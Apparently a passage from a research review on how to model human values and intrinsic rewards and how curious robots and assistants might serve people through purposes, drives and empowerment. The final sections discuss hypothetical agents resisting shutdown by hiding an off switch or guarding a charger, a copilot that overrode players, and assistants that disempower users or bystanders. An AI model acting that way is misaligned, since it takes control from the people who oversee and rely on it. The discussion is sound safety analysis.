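If she has no feelings about the injection itself, vaccination is worth 30 to her. If she finds the injection unpleasant and $r(o)$ is −5, vaccination is worth 25. If she is already immune, vaccination has no impact, so only the −5 for unpleasantness remains.

An observer who knows Miriam's beliefs and that she values vaccination at 30 can also work backwards to find that she values avoiding flu at 100. The observer can then predict that she would value a face mask at 10 if she thought it would cut her risk of flu from 0.4 to 0.3, even if she has never worn one.

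The formula can count the same value twice when outcomes form a chain. Suppose flu matters to Miriam only because it would make her miss a concert, and missing it is worth −100 to her. The formula then gives flu a value of −100. Applying it to "no flu" as well gives +100, because staying healthy lets her attend, and the value of vaccination becomes 60 instead of 30. Fixing the value of "no flu" at 0 avoids this double counting.

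### A reward that depends on what the person knows

Flu is about equally unpleasant whatever Miriam knows about it, so it does no harm to treat $r(o)$ as fixed. Now consider Clara, who is learning a piano exercise and enjoys it only while she is improving. In the first week her wrong notes fall from 20 to 12, in the second from 12 to 7, and by the tenth she makes none. If her enjoyment equals the fall in wrong notes, $r(o)$ is 8 in the first week, 5 in the second and eventually 0. The outcome, that Clara plays the exercise on a Tuesday evening, has not changed. The reward must therefore depend on $k$, what she knows and can do:

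$$V(o,k) = r(o,k) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}_k(o, x_i)$$

In de Font-Reaulx's formula, Miriam's knowledge affects the impacts because they depend on her beliefs. The piano example shows that her knowledge must also affect the reward. He does not draw this conclusion, but Lidayan and colleagues give it a formal basis. A reward function defined only on the state of the world cannot, in general, represent a curiosity reward, but one that also takes in the agent's history can.

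The first formula can work in principle if we describe the outcome more precisely. De Font-Reaulx allows outcomes to be as detailed as we like, so we could say that Clara values "playing the exercise while still improving", and that this never changes. But to know which evenings fit that description, an observer still has to keep track of her skill.

Practice also changes $k$, so each session makes later ones less fun. Suppose playing well at an upcoming recital is worth 40 to Clara, and a week's practice raises her chance of doing so by 0.1, which adds a value of 4. The exercise is worth 12 to her in the first week, but only the 4 from the recital remains once she has mastered it. An assistant that recorded 12 as the exercise's fixed value would keep suggesting it. One that tracked her progress could keep the exercise as preparation for the recital and find her something harder to enjoy.

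### A separate level for choosing goals

Saying that Clara's enjoyment depended on wrong notes assumes that she had the goal of playing the right ones. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, argue that such goals are the source of reward. They start from what they call the reward paradox. A game-playing program receives its score as a number, but an animal does not. It gets a taste or a feeling of warmth and must work out for itself how good that is.

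Their solution revives Clark Hull's idea that behaviour corrects imbalances, and extends it from bodily needs to goals such as financial security or professional status. A person has a current position $\theta_t$ and a desired position $\theta^*$ on many dimensions at once, and the reward is the reduction in the distance between them:

$$R_{t+1} = \lVert \theta_t - \theta^* \rVert - \lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta^* \rVert$$

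Suppose Clara is 4 units short of her goal at the piano and 3 units short of the social life she wants, which puts her 5 units from her ideal in a straight line. If an evening's reward is how much closer it brings her to that ideal, an evening of practice that gains one unit is worth 0.76, and an evening with friends that gains one unit is worth 0.53. Once she is only 2 units short at the piano, the same evening of practice is worth 0.44 and the evening with friends 0.78. An observer who assumed a fixed reward for each activity would wrongly conclude that her tastes had changed.

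With a single goal, this is the same formula as competence progress, the reward that Oudeyer and Kaplan proposed for robots that set their own goals. Both ideas therefore predict that Clara's exercise stops being rewarding once she can play it. The desired position is harder to specify for curiosity. Robert White argued against Hull that exploration reflects no deficit, and Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour.

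Juechems and colleagues (2019) had people stock a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and paid them according to whichever animal they had fewer of. People tended to restore the balance, and activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice did so. The experiment shows that people can keep two totals level when they are paid to, but it doesn't establish that they weigh piano practice against friendship in this way.

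The theory also needs an account of where goals come from. Juechems and Summerfield admit that they don't know. They suspect that the process is partly arbitrary and closely tied to a person's sense of identity. Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, offers one possible answer. He distinguishes basic values, which are inborn, from the ultimate values that guide a person everywhere. In his model the brain picks the ultimate value that best serves the basic ones across all the situations it expects to face. He illustrates this with Alexander the Great, using invented probabilities that each way of life would bring inborn rewards such as admiration:

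| Ultimate value | On the battlefield | In the palace | In the public square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

If the three settings are equally common, Alexander chooses conquest and pursues it even in the palace, where luxury would be more rewarding. Rigoli suggests that the brain does this because following one rule everywhere is easier than working out what is best each time. Strong cues can still override the rule, as when the sight of wine makes Alexander forget his campaign.

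Samuel Gershman's model of goal choice instead favours goals that a person has underestimated. It suits an afternoon's play, while Rigoli's model is better for lifelong commitments. Nobody has shown that people use either model. But Rigoli and Gershman both found that they needed one process for choosing a goal and another for pursuing it, and a theory of human values probably needs the same separation. Otherwise it would have to treat each new game a child invents as a change in the child's basic rewards.

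### Reward kept apart from learned value

When Miriam gets vaccinated against flu, inverse reinforcement learning may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. De Font-Reaulx objects that this inference mistakes total value for reward. It describes her wrongly and gives no reason to think she cares about flu.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show that even a slight mistake of this kind can be disastrous. In their example, an agent has to wait a long time for a chance to enter a middle state. The middle state gives a reward of −1, but the agent can go straight from there to a prize, after which the waiting begins again. Suppose the wait averages 100 steps and the prize is worth 20. An agent that always goes for the prize gains 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

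Now suppose the agent's learned reward gives the middle state +1, a twentieth of the prize, because that state leads to the prize. Under this learned reward, staying in the middle earns 1 per step, while going for the prize earns only about 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and the person it works for loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

An agent learning Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there, because its learned reward was high on the ladder. Marklund and colleagues trace the problem to a common way of learning from preferences, which assumes that people judge only the rewards within the stretches of behaviour they compare. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. The researchers proved that when people do this while comparing single steps from the same starting point, the method recovers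 the value function instead of the reward. With longer stretches, it recovers a mixture of the two. This is a serious problem for the view that preferences are enough, because the method fails to recover the reward even though the preferences in the proof are perfectly accurate.

The danger is greatest when the real reward is hard to repeat and the step before it is easy to repeat. Curiosity often fits, since nobody can make the same discovery twice. If Ana opens guidebooks to discover places, an assistant that treated opening them as her goal could give her far too many guidebooks.

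The distinction is less clear when a means turns into an end. Animals will work for a token they have learned to associate with food, even when the work no longer leads to food, and Rigoli thinks people adopt ultimate values in a similar way. *Reward is not the optimization target* makes a related argument that reward shapes how trained AI agents think and act but need not become what they want. Similarly, Clara may have started practising because progress felt good and may now care about the music.

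Sotala suggests how to tell instrumental values from intrinsic ones. A purely instrumental value loses its appeal when it no longer leads to the original reward, while an intrinsic value remains appealing. The test is useful but slow, because an old habit can also persist for a while after the reward has gone.

Knowing which rewards are inborn would help. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, describe human values as a combination of values shared by all mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of cultural change. For the mammalian part, they use seven emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp identified: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. They propose that a machine should start with these as a rough estimate of what people value and refine it by watching people. The machine might then need fewer examples and make fewer harmful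 mistakes while learning.

With this starting point, a machine would at least predict play. But seeking covers both an animal's search for food and its exploration of a new place, so it wouldn't help an observer decide whether Ana tried a café out of curiosity or for the coffee. Sarma and Hay propose the idea for research but don't test it.

### Change over a lifetime

Clara's interest in one exercise can fade in weeks while her love of learning stays the same. Over years, what she finds rewarding may itself change, partly because of other people. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, modeled how this could happen. A learner moved around a small grid, receiving a small penalty for each step forward and a reward from a caregiver whenever it reached a green square. The caregiver left after 6,000 rounds, and an ordinary learner soon stopped going to the square because it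 no longer got a reward there.

Another learner had trained a neural network to predict the caregiver's rewards, and used the predictions as its own rewards once it was alone:

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

Here $R_e$ is the reward from the environment, $R_s$ is the caregiver's reward, and $R_i$ is the learner's prediction of $R_s$. $P$ is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. Once its caregiver was gone, this learner did as well as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could also keep learning in grids with five obstacles after starting in grids with one.

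The same method worked when the caregiver rewarded the learner for helping another agent reach the square. The learner had to move a boulder out of the other agent's way, and it kept doing so after the caregiver left. This method lets other people help shape the learner's values, which the usual curiosity formulas do not. But the learner could also confuse means with ends. If the caregiver had praised it for moving the boulder, it might have concluded that moving boulders was the goal.

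When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave the network only a twelfth as much training, the learner went round in loops that its faulty network rewarded and reached the square less often. They interpret this as incomplete internalization. People may also misunderstand what their parents valued, but a grid-world experiment can't measure how often. Another limitation is that the model's internal reward stops changing when the caregiver leaves, whereas people often question their upbringing. Rigoli suggests that childhood and adolescence may be especially important periods for forming ultimate values, and that people are more open to change when they are unsure which value to pursue.

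Some families celebrate curiosity and others discourage it, so upbringing could plausibly change how much weight a person gives to an inborn reward for learning. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner leave open what kind of internal model could recognise and reward curiosity. In their grids, the caregiver always rewarded the same kind of result, even though the green square was in a different place each time. A caregiver who wants to encourage curiosity has to praise different things depending on what the child already knows.

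### Predictions that could fail

Each of these additions makes a theory more flexible, which is both useful and risky. If researchers can choose $r(o,k)$ after seeing what Clara does, they can explain anything she does. They can say she stopped playing because she had stopped learning, or kept playing because she was still learning something. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that behaviour alone can't determine a person's rewards even when those rewards are fixed, and letting them depend on knowledge adds more possibilities.

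Of Sotala's criteria, testability is the one his theory most clearly fails. To meet it, researchers would need to choose the form of the reward in advance and measure the person's knowledge separately, which none of these proposals spells out. Suppose Clara's teacher moves the mastered exercise into a harder key. If Clara enjoys progress, her interest should return as soon as she starts improving again. If she simply liked the exercise, its appeal should never have faded. If her reward comes from approaching a goal, her interest should return only if she decides she wants to play in the new key.

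De Font-Reaulx's formula is easier to test because it gives numbers. If Miriam learns that the vaccine would only cut her risk from 0.4 to 0.2, its value to her should fall from 30 to 20. Researchers could ask people to value a set of outcomes, teach them something new about how the outcomes are connected, and check whether their answers change by the amount the formula predicts.

### Which motives deserve weight?

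A theory could predict Clara's and Miriam's choices perfectly without specifying which of their motives an assistant should serve. Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, examines the possible rule that AI systems should aim at people's reward functions, by which he means inborn dispositions to treat some things as good or bad when learning what to value. We are born disposed to treat food and some social contact as good, while we learn to value books, sports and particular friends. He judges the rule by asking whether a life that scored highly on a person's reward function would be good for that person.

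There is a reasonable case that it would. A high-reward life would include plenty of food, little physical suffering and, if social rewards require them, real relationships. It would be most likely to lack knowledge, achievement and the development of abilities. Butlin replies that progress in learning may itself be rewarding, as Schmidhuber and Oudeyer's group proposed, in which case a high-reward life would also involve knowledge and skill.

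That reply depends on how strongly people are drawn to learning progress, and the evidence is mixed. In Ten and colleagues' monster game, many players favored activities where they were making progress, but others seemed to avoid them. A reward for progress also doesn't depend on what someone is learning, so a video game with endless levels, each slightly harder than the last, could provide as much reward as medical school.

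Butlin also gives several reasons for doubt. If Barto is right that the part of us that learns from reward is only one component of the brain, direct brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life. If reward is pleasure, Robert Nozick's imaginary Experience Machine, which feeds people pleasant illusions, could also produce one, and many philosophers think such a life would not be good. People may also have several learning systems with different reward functions, so there might be no single function to aim at. Butlin cites Juechems and Summerfield for a more basic doubt, that people may not have reward functions at all. In their theory, reward is a by-product of the distance to many goals, and it changes whenever the goals do.

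Preferences are the obvious alternative target, but they need a rule too. De Font-Reaulx raises the case of someone who smokes because he falsely believes it is nearly harmless. Suppose smoking gives him a pleasure worth 5 and raises his chance of an illness worth −100 by 0.2. Smoking is then worth 5 according to his beliefs and −15 according to the facts. The formula gives both values but doesn't determine which one an assistant should act on.

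Sotala suggests that a machine should check whether what it plans to do fits the person's existing values before acting. This would rule out rewriting someone's brain to make them easier to please, unless they wanted that. The check works less well when the person's values conflict. For example, Ana might spend every evening scrolling through new videos and wish that she didn't. Another video would satisfy her love of novelty but go against her wish to stop, so the machine would still have to know which of the two represents what she wants.

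Google DeepMind (2020), summarising a paper on values in AI, points out that technical work alone can't settle which values to choose. Better measurements could show how strong Ana's curiosity is and whether she enjoys the videos or merely wants them. But whether her wish to stop should outweigh her curiosity is a moral question, and the answer also depends on how much say she wants an assistant to have.

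## Can a self-motivated machine serve people without inferring all their values?

Researchers are already building robots that choose what to learn, although nobody has a theory of values good enough to weigh Ana's love of novelty against her wish to stop scrolling. In open-ended learning, a robot explores without an assigned task, guided by rewards such as novelty or learning progress, and people give it jobs later. In a laboratory with a few toys, the robot will probably have learned whatever someone asks it to do. A house offers far more to learn, so the robot could spend a month learning the sounds cutlery makes and still be unable to lay a table. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, also warn that it might search a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room.

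A designer can make a self-motivated machine useful in at least two ways without first working out everything its owner cares about. The designer can give the machine purposes that limit what it explores, or reward it for increasing the owner's control over her surroundings, so that she herself can pursue whatever she values.

### Giving the robot a purpose

A purpose is what a designer or user wants from the robot, described in a way that doesn't depend on the setting. One of Baldassarre and colleagues' examples is having fruit sorted into containers, which could mean bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one kitchen, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another. The robot holds its own version of each purpose, called a need if the designer built it in and a mission if the robot acquired it while operating, usually from a user. Keeping the battery charged is a need. Curiosity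 can also be a need, in which case it competes with the robot's other needs and missions.

The robot is aligned with its user on a purpose when the robot's version of that purpose and the user's version specify the same states of the world. This requires much less than a theory of human values, because the robot doesn't have to know why anyone wants the fruit sorted.

In a 2025 revision, Baldassarre and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the autonomy-alignment problem and divide it into four parts. Their example is a robot that should visit a person during the day and keep itself charged.

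The robot first needs the right mission. A designer could build it in, the user could explain it in words, or the robot could generalise from examples that the user approves. Here the user explains it but says nothing about nights, so the robot sometimes wanders up to her while she is asleep. Next, the robot must work out what "near the person" means in this house, a step called grounding. Then it must become competent at getting there, perhaps by learning to open doors. It can reward itself for succeeding, as other robots that set their own goals do.

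The remaining part is arbitration between purposes. One option is a strict ranking, with safety always first. Another is a weighted sum:

$$U = \sum_i \pi_i\, u_i$$

where $u_i$ is how well a situation serves purpose $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the priority of that purpose. In the example, visiting starts with a priority of 10 and charging with 2. Suppose a visit has a utility of 1, and charging has a utility of 4 when the battery is nearly flat. Visiting then scores 10 and charging 8, so the robot keeps visiting until it runs down. When the user lowers the priority of visiting to 5, the robot charges instead. If the battery is half full and charging has a utility of only 1, visiting wins by 5 to 2.

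The user also gives night-time visits a negative utility, so the robot leaves her alone while she sleeps. Baldassarre and colleagues recommend using priorities to compare purposes and utilities to compare outcomes within a purpose. Otherwise, a change meant to protect the battery could also distort which visits the robot prefers.

The example illustrates the method and was not run as an experiment. It also shows a drawback: the user discovers what she left out only after the robot has disturbed her sleep and nearly drained its battery. Finding out afterwards is tolerable when the mistake is a disruptive visit, but not when it injures someone.

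Curiosity is most useful when the user doesn't yet know what she will ask for. A robot that only has to sort her fruit today needs one good arrangement, but if she will make many different requests about fruit, it should become good at as many arrangements as possible. It can use intrinsic rewards to practise them.

Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre tested this in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025), using a simulated arm with three coloured cubes and two boxes. The user told it to learn to manipulate blue objects, or green ones, and a language model picked out the relevant cube. The program started the arm near that cube and added two rewards to the usual curiosity reward, one for coming within 15 cm of the cube and one for lifting it 5 cm.

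The arm became better at handling the chosen cube than two programs that explored without a purpose. It learned to put the cube in a box, which the others had not begun to learn, but it lost some skill with the other cube. Most conditions had only three training runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The designers also chose to reward nearness and lifting, which probably explains some of the improvement.

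### From a vague request to a formula

Later work hands more of this job to language models. In the system of Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, one model questions the user until she says it has understood her. A second turns the agreed description into missions with weights. A third writes a "drive" for each mission, a formula that equals zero when the mission is complete and grows as the robot gets further from completing it. For putting a red apple on the right side of a table, the drive was

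$$\max(0,\ 0.5 - x_{\text{red}})$$

where $x_{\text{red}}$ is the apple's position from left to right. At 0.2 the drive is 0.3, and beyond 0.5 it is zero. Strictly, an apple that had rolled off the right-hand edge would satisfy this formula too.

The researchers wrote 45 vague requests for three tasks, imitating people who know nothing about robots. Descriptions developed through conversation were much closer to the intended meaning than those the model produced alone. Pictures of the desired result cut the average conversation from 4.5 rounds to 3, but didn't make the final description much more accurate.

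The drives were less reliable. When the task was to stack cylinders by size, an expert judged them invalid in 6 of 15 cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues blame descriptions that were still ambiguous even though the user had accepted them, so it isn't enough to let the user decide when the robot has understood. The researchers noticed that a clear description produced essentially the same drives every time, while an ambiguous one often produced different drives. They suggest that the robot ask again when the drives differ, which seems an easy and sensible check.

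They also tested the full system in simulation and on a physical robot. The task was to put a red cylinder in a box, or press a green button if the cylinder was out of reach. The system consistently succeeded in three or four steps.

### A robot with values of its own

Purposes still have to come from somebody. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, instead gave a simulated household robot a set of abstract values and let it decide what to do. Their system, ValuePlanner, uses seven values adapted from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. They include achievement, hedonism, stewardship (here, looking after the home) and separate kinds of security for the body and the surroundings. A persona is a list of weights on these values, and the robot tries to maximise

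$$\Delta V = \sum_t \mathbf{w}^{\top} \Delta \mathbf{V}_t$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights and $\Delta \mathbf{V}_t$ is how much the action at time $t$ contributes to each value. Suppose cleaning the kitchen adds 5 units of stewardship and playing a game adds 6 of hedonism. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, cleaning is worth 4 and the game 1.2. With the weights reversed, cleaning is worth 1 and the game 4.8.

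A language model proposes subgoals, then criticises and revises its own list. A conventional planning program finds the actions for each subgoal or shows that no sequence of actions would achieve it. This catches many of the impossible plans that language models tend to produce.

ValuePlanner achieved more of what its persona valued than four other systems did, with an average value gain of 17.08 over ten scenarios, compared with 11.91 for the best of the others. It also used about 16 kinds of action, while none of the others averaged more than 11. But its behaviour didn't make the persona's priorities easier to recognise. When a language model tried to infer them from the robot's behaviour, its ranking's agreement with the real one was 0.80 for ValuePlanner, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the highest score among the others was 0.81.

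Most of the lead came from self-criticism, since the score without it was 12.42. Language models both revised the plans and scored the results, so the robot may have partly been learning to produce plans that language models rate highly. Zhang and colleagues found that the scores correlated strongly with the judgments of 13 people, which makes this less likely. Letting the robot revise its remaining plans after each success did not raise the score, which was 18.30 without this feature.

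The experiments don't show that ValuePlanner can serve anyone, because the values belong to the robot and it is alone in the home. The researchers left out universalism, which covers concern for everyone's welfare, and merged care for others into stewardship because there was no one else to care for. An engineer could replace the persona's weights with Ana's, but someone would still have to infer those seven numbers, which should be easier than inferring a complete reward function.

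### Rewarding the machine for someone else's empowerment

Researchers first used empowerment, an agent's influence over what it will sense next, to motivate machines, but a machine can also calculate it for a person. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed the reward

$$r = r^{\text{task}} + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}(s)$$

where $r^{\text{task}}$ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, $\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}(s)$ is the person's empowerment in state $s$, and $c$ is its weight. In one of their illustrations, a robot controls several doors and doesn't know where a person wants to go. It opens two doors that lead to different places. It gains nothing by opening a third that is too small for her, or a fourth that leads to somewhere she can already reach.

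They compared this with goal inference, in which the robot guesses the person's destination from her movements. A simulated person stood in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side, and the robot could move the blocks. The results over 100 trials were:

| Robot's method | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Told the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Inferred it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
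| Inferred it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred it from all squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raised her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on the square the person wanted. She then waited beside it, which gave the robot no further clue about her goal. A robot that raised her empowerment would have moved the block to give her more room. But the empowerment robot was slower, and Du and colleagues accept that goal inference is better when the possible goals are few and known.

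They then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the researchers instead simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17% with an otherwise similar copilot without empowerment. Players also found that the empowerment copilot made the task easier. They rated their own control higher with it (4.7 out of 7, against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

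This is good evidence that the bonus helped, but not that it can replace knowledge of what people want. Both copilots also learned from a reward for landing at the right place, although they couldn't see where that was. And the researchers chose $c$ by testing which value gave the most landings with simulated pilots. When they set it too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

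### Do people always want more options?

The copilot kept the lander hovering because a lander that has touched down has few places left to go. Many human goals also close off possibilities, such as choosing a café, finishing a book or making a promise. Sometimes having fewer options is the goal itself, as when Ana asks her phone to block videos after ten o'clock.

Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead changes how empowerment is measured. Its "effective empowerment" is meant to help people reach the states they want, rather than every possible state, without requiring a model of their rewards. The paper reports that agents trained this way could help in a more complex version of the block-moving task and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. This addresses the hovering problem better than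 Ana's, because if she keeps opening videos she wishes she didn't watch, her behaviour suggests that she wants to reach them.

For language-model assistants, the same idea leads to a simple rule about when to stop writing. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that learns to complete only the predictable part of a text or program. The method takes examples of human writing and finds the longest continuation whose total probability, according to a language model, stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The first three have a combined probability of 0.68, but the fourth reduces it to 0.27, so the assistant writes three words and leaves the next decision to the writer. Under certain assumptions, the calculation gives an approximate upper limit on how much empowerment was carried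 by the text the writer skipped.

This avoids guessing what the program is for, but predictable text can still be worth writing oneself. A student learning to code needs to practice the routine parts that an expert would gladly skip, much as Clara enjoyed an exercise that any trained pianist could play.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of whether assistants support people's agency, includes a group in which a simulated user, typically a student, asks for guidance without the answer. The assistant scores well if it gives background and support but leaves the solution to the user. The paper connects this to empowerment because learning increases what a person can do later. An assistant would therefore have to measure empowerment over months to detect the benefit, which a calculation that covers only the next few words would miss.

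User satisfaction may not reveal the problem either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI assistants and found meaningful potential for disempowerment. It warns that training assistants for short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that disempowers people in the long term. The paper calls for randomised trials, which could show whether assistants cause disempowerment.

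### Who decides, and for whom?

In the purpose framework, the designer sets the robot's needs before it enters a home, and users add missions afterwards. The user in the example could change the priority of visits, but the priority of charging was fixed. When a language model translates her request, it also fills gaps with assumptions about what people usually mean. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues regard this cultural knowledge as an advantage and rely on the user to correct mistakes. She can do that with apples on a table, where she can see what went wrong. Correcting mistakes is harder when she shares the model's assumption or doesn't know it made one.

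Both approaches become harder when more than one person is involved. Baldassarre and colleagues allow for several users and suggest that priorities could change with whoever is present. If one flatmate wants the robot's company at night and the other wants quiet, though, the framework can represent the conflict but doesn't determine whose preference should prevail.

Empowerment has a similar problem, which also affects people the assistant isn't serving. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant trained to help one user can reduce a bystander's influence. If the bystander's actions could lead to four different outcomes without the assistant but only one with it, she has lost 2 bits of empowerment.

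An obvious remedy is to count everyone's empowerment, but the designer then has to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Suppose a robot can give Ana 3 bits of empowerment by taking 2 from her neighbour. It should do so if its rule is to maximise the total, but not if its rule is to leave nobody worse off. Choosing between these rules requires a judgment about fairness, the kind of judgment that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

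### Would an empowerment-seeking agent seek control?

A machine that maximises its own empowerment raises a more serious worry. Baldassarre and colleagues summarise the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that highly capable agents with almost any goal are likely to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist modification because doing so helps them reach that goal. An agent rewarded for its own empowerment has influence as its goal. Once Ana switches it off, it can't affect anything, so an agent that looks far enough ahead has a reason to hide the switch.

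This argument rests on the definition of the reward, but an agent with that reward could also behave less alarmingly. It is rewarded for influence over what it senses, which needn't involve people. The imaginary robot that preferred a lever with four settings might spend all its time at a mixing desk, which has many more settings. The danger would depend on how far ahead the agent plans and whether it can recognise that people could take the desk away.

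Assistance methods avoid rewarding the machine's own influence. Du and colleagues see rewarding the person's empowerment as a systematic way to keep a helpful assistant from constricting the person. But their hovering copilot took over the controls while pursuing a reward meant to preserve the player's options. It was maximising a rough substitute for empowerment, so a better measure might have prevented this. Even so, any assistant rewarded for increasing people's options has some incentive to take charge when that would increase them more effectively.

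Du and colleagues also mention a proposal by Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani to reward a robot for how much a person's actions affect it. Ana's off switch would increase this reward because pressing it greatly changes what the robot does, so hiding the switch would lower the reward. However, the robot could also get a high reward by doing something different every time Ana coughed.

The purpose framework can give safety needs priority over every mission, which helps with dangers the designer foresaw. But it also lets robots create their own missions to support existing ones, and a robot's needs can include staying charged and in working order. A capable robot might therefore decide to guard its charger. In Baldassarre and colleagues' example, the user corrected the robot by changing its utilities and priorities, which she could do only because the robot's purposes gave it no reason to stop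 her.
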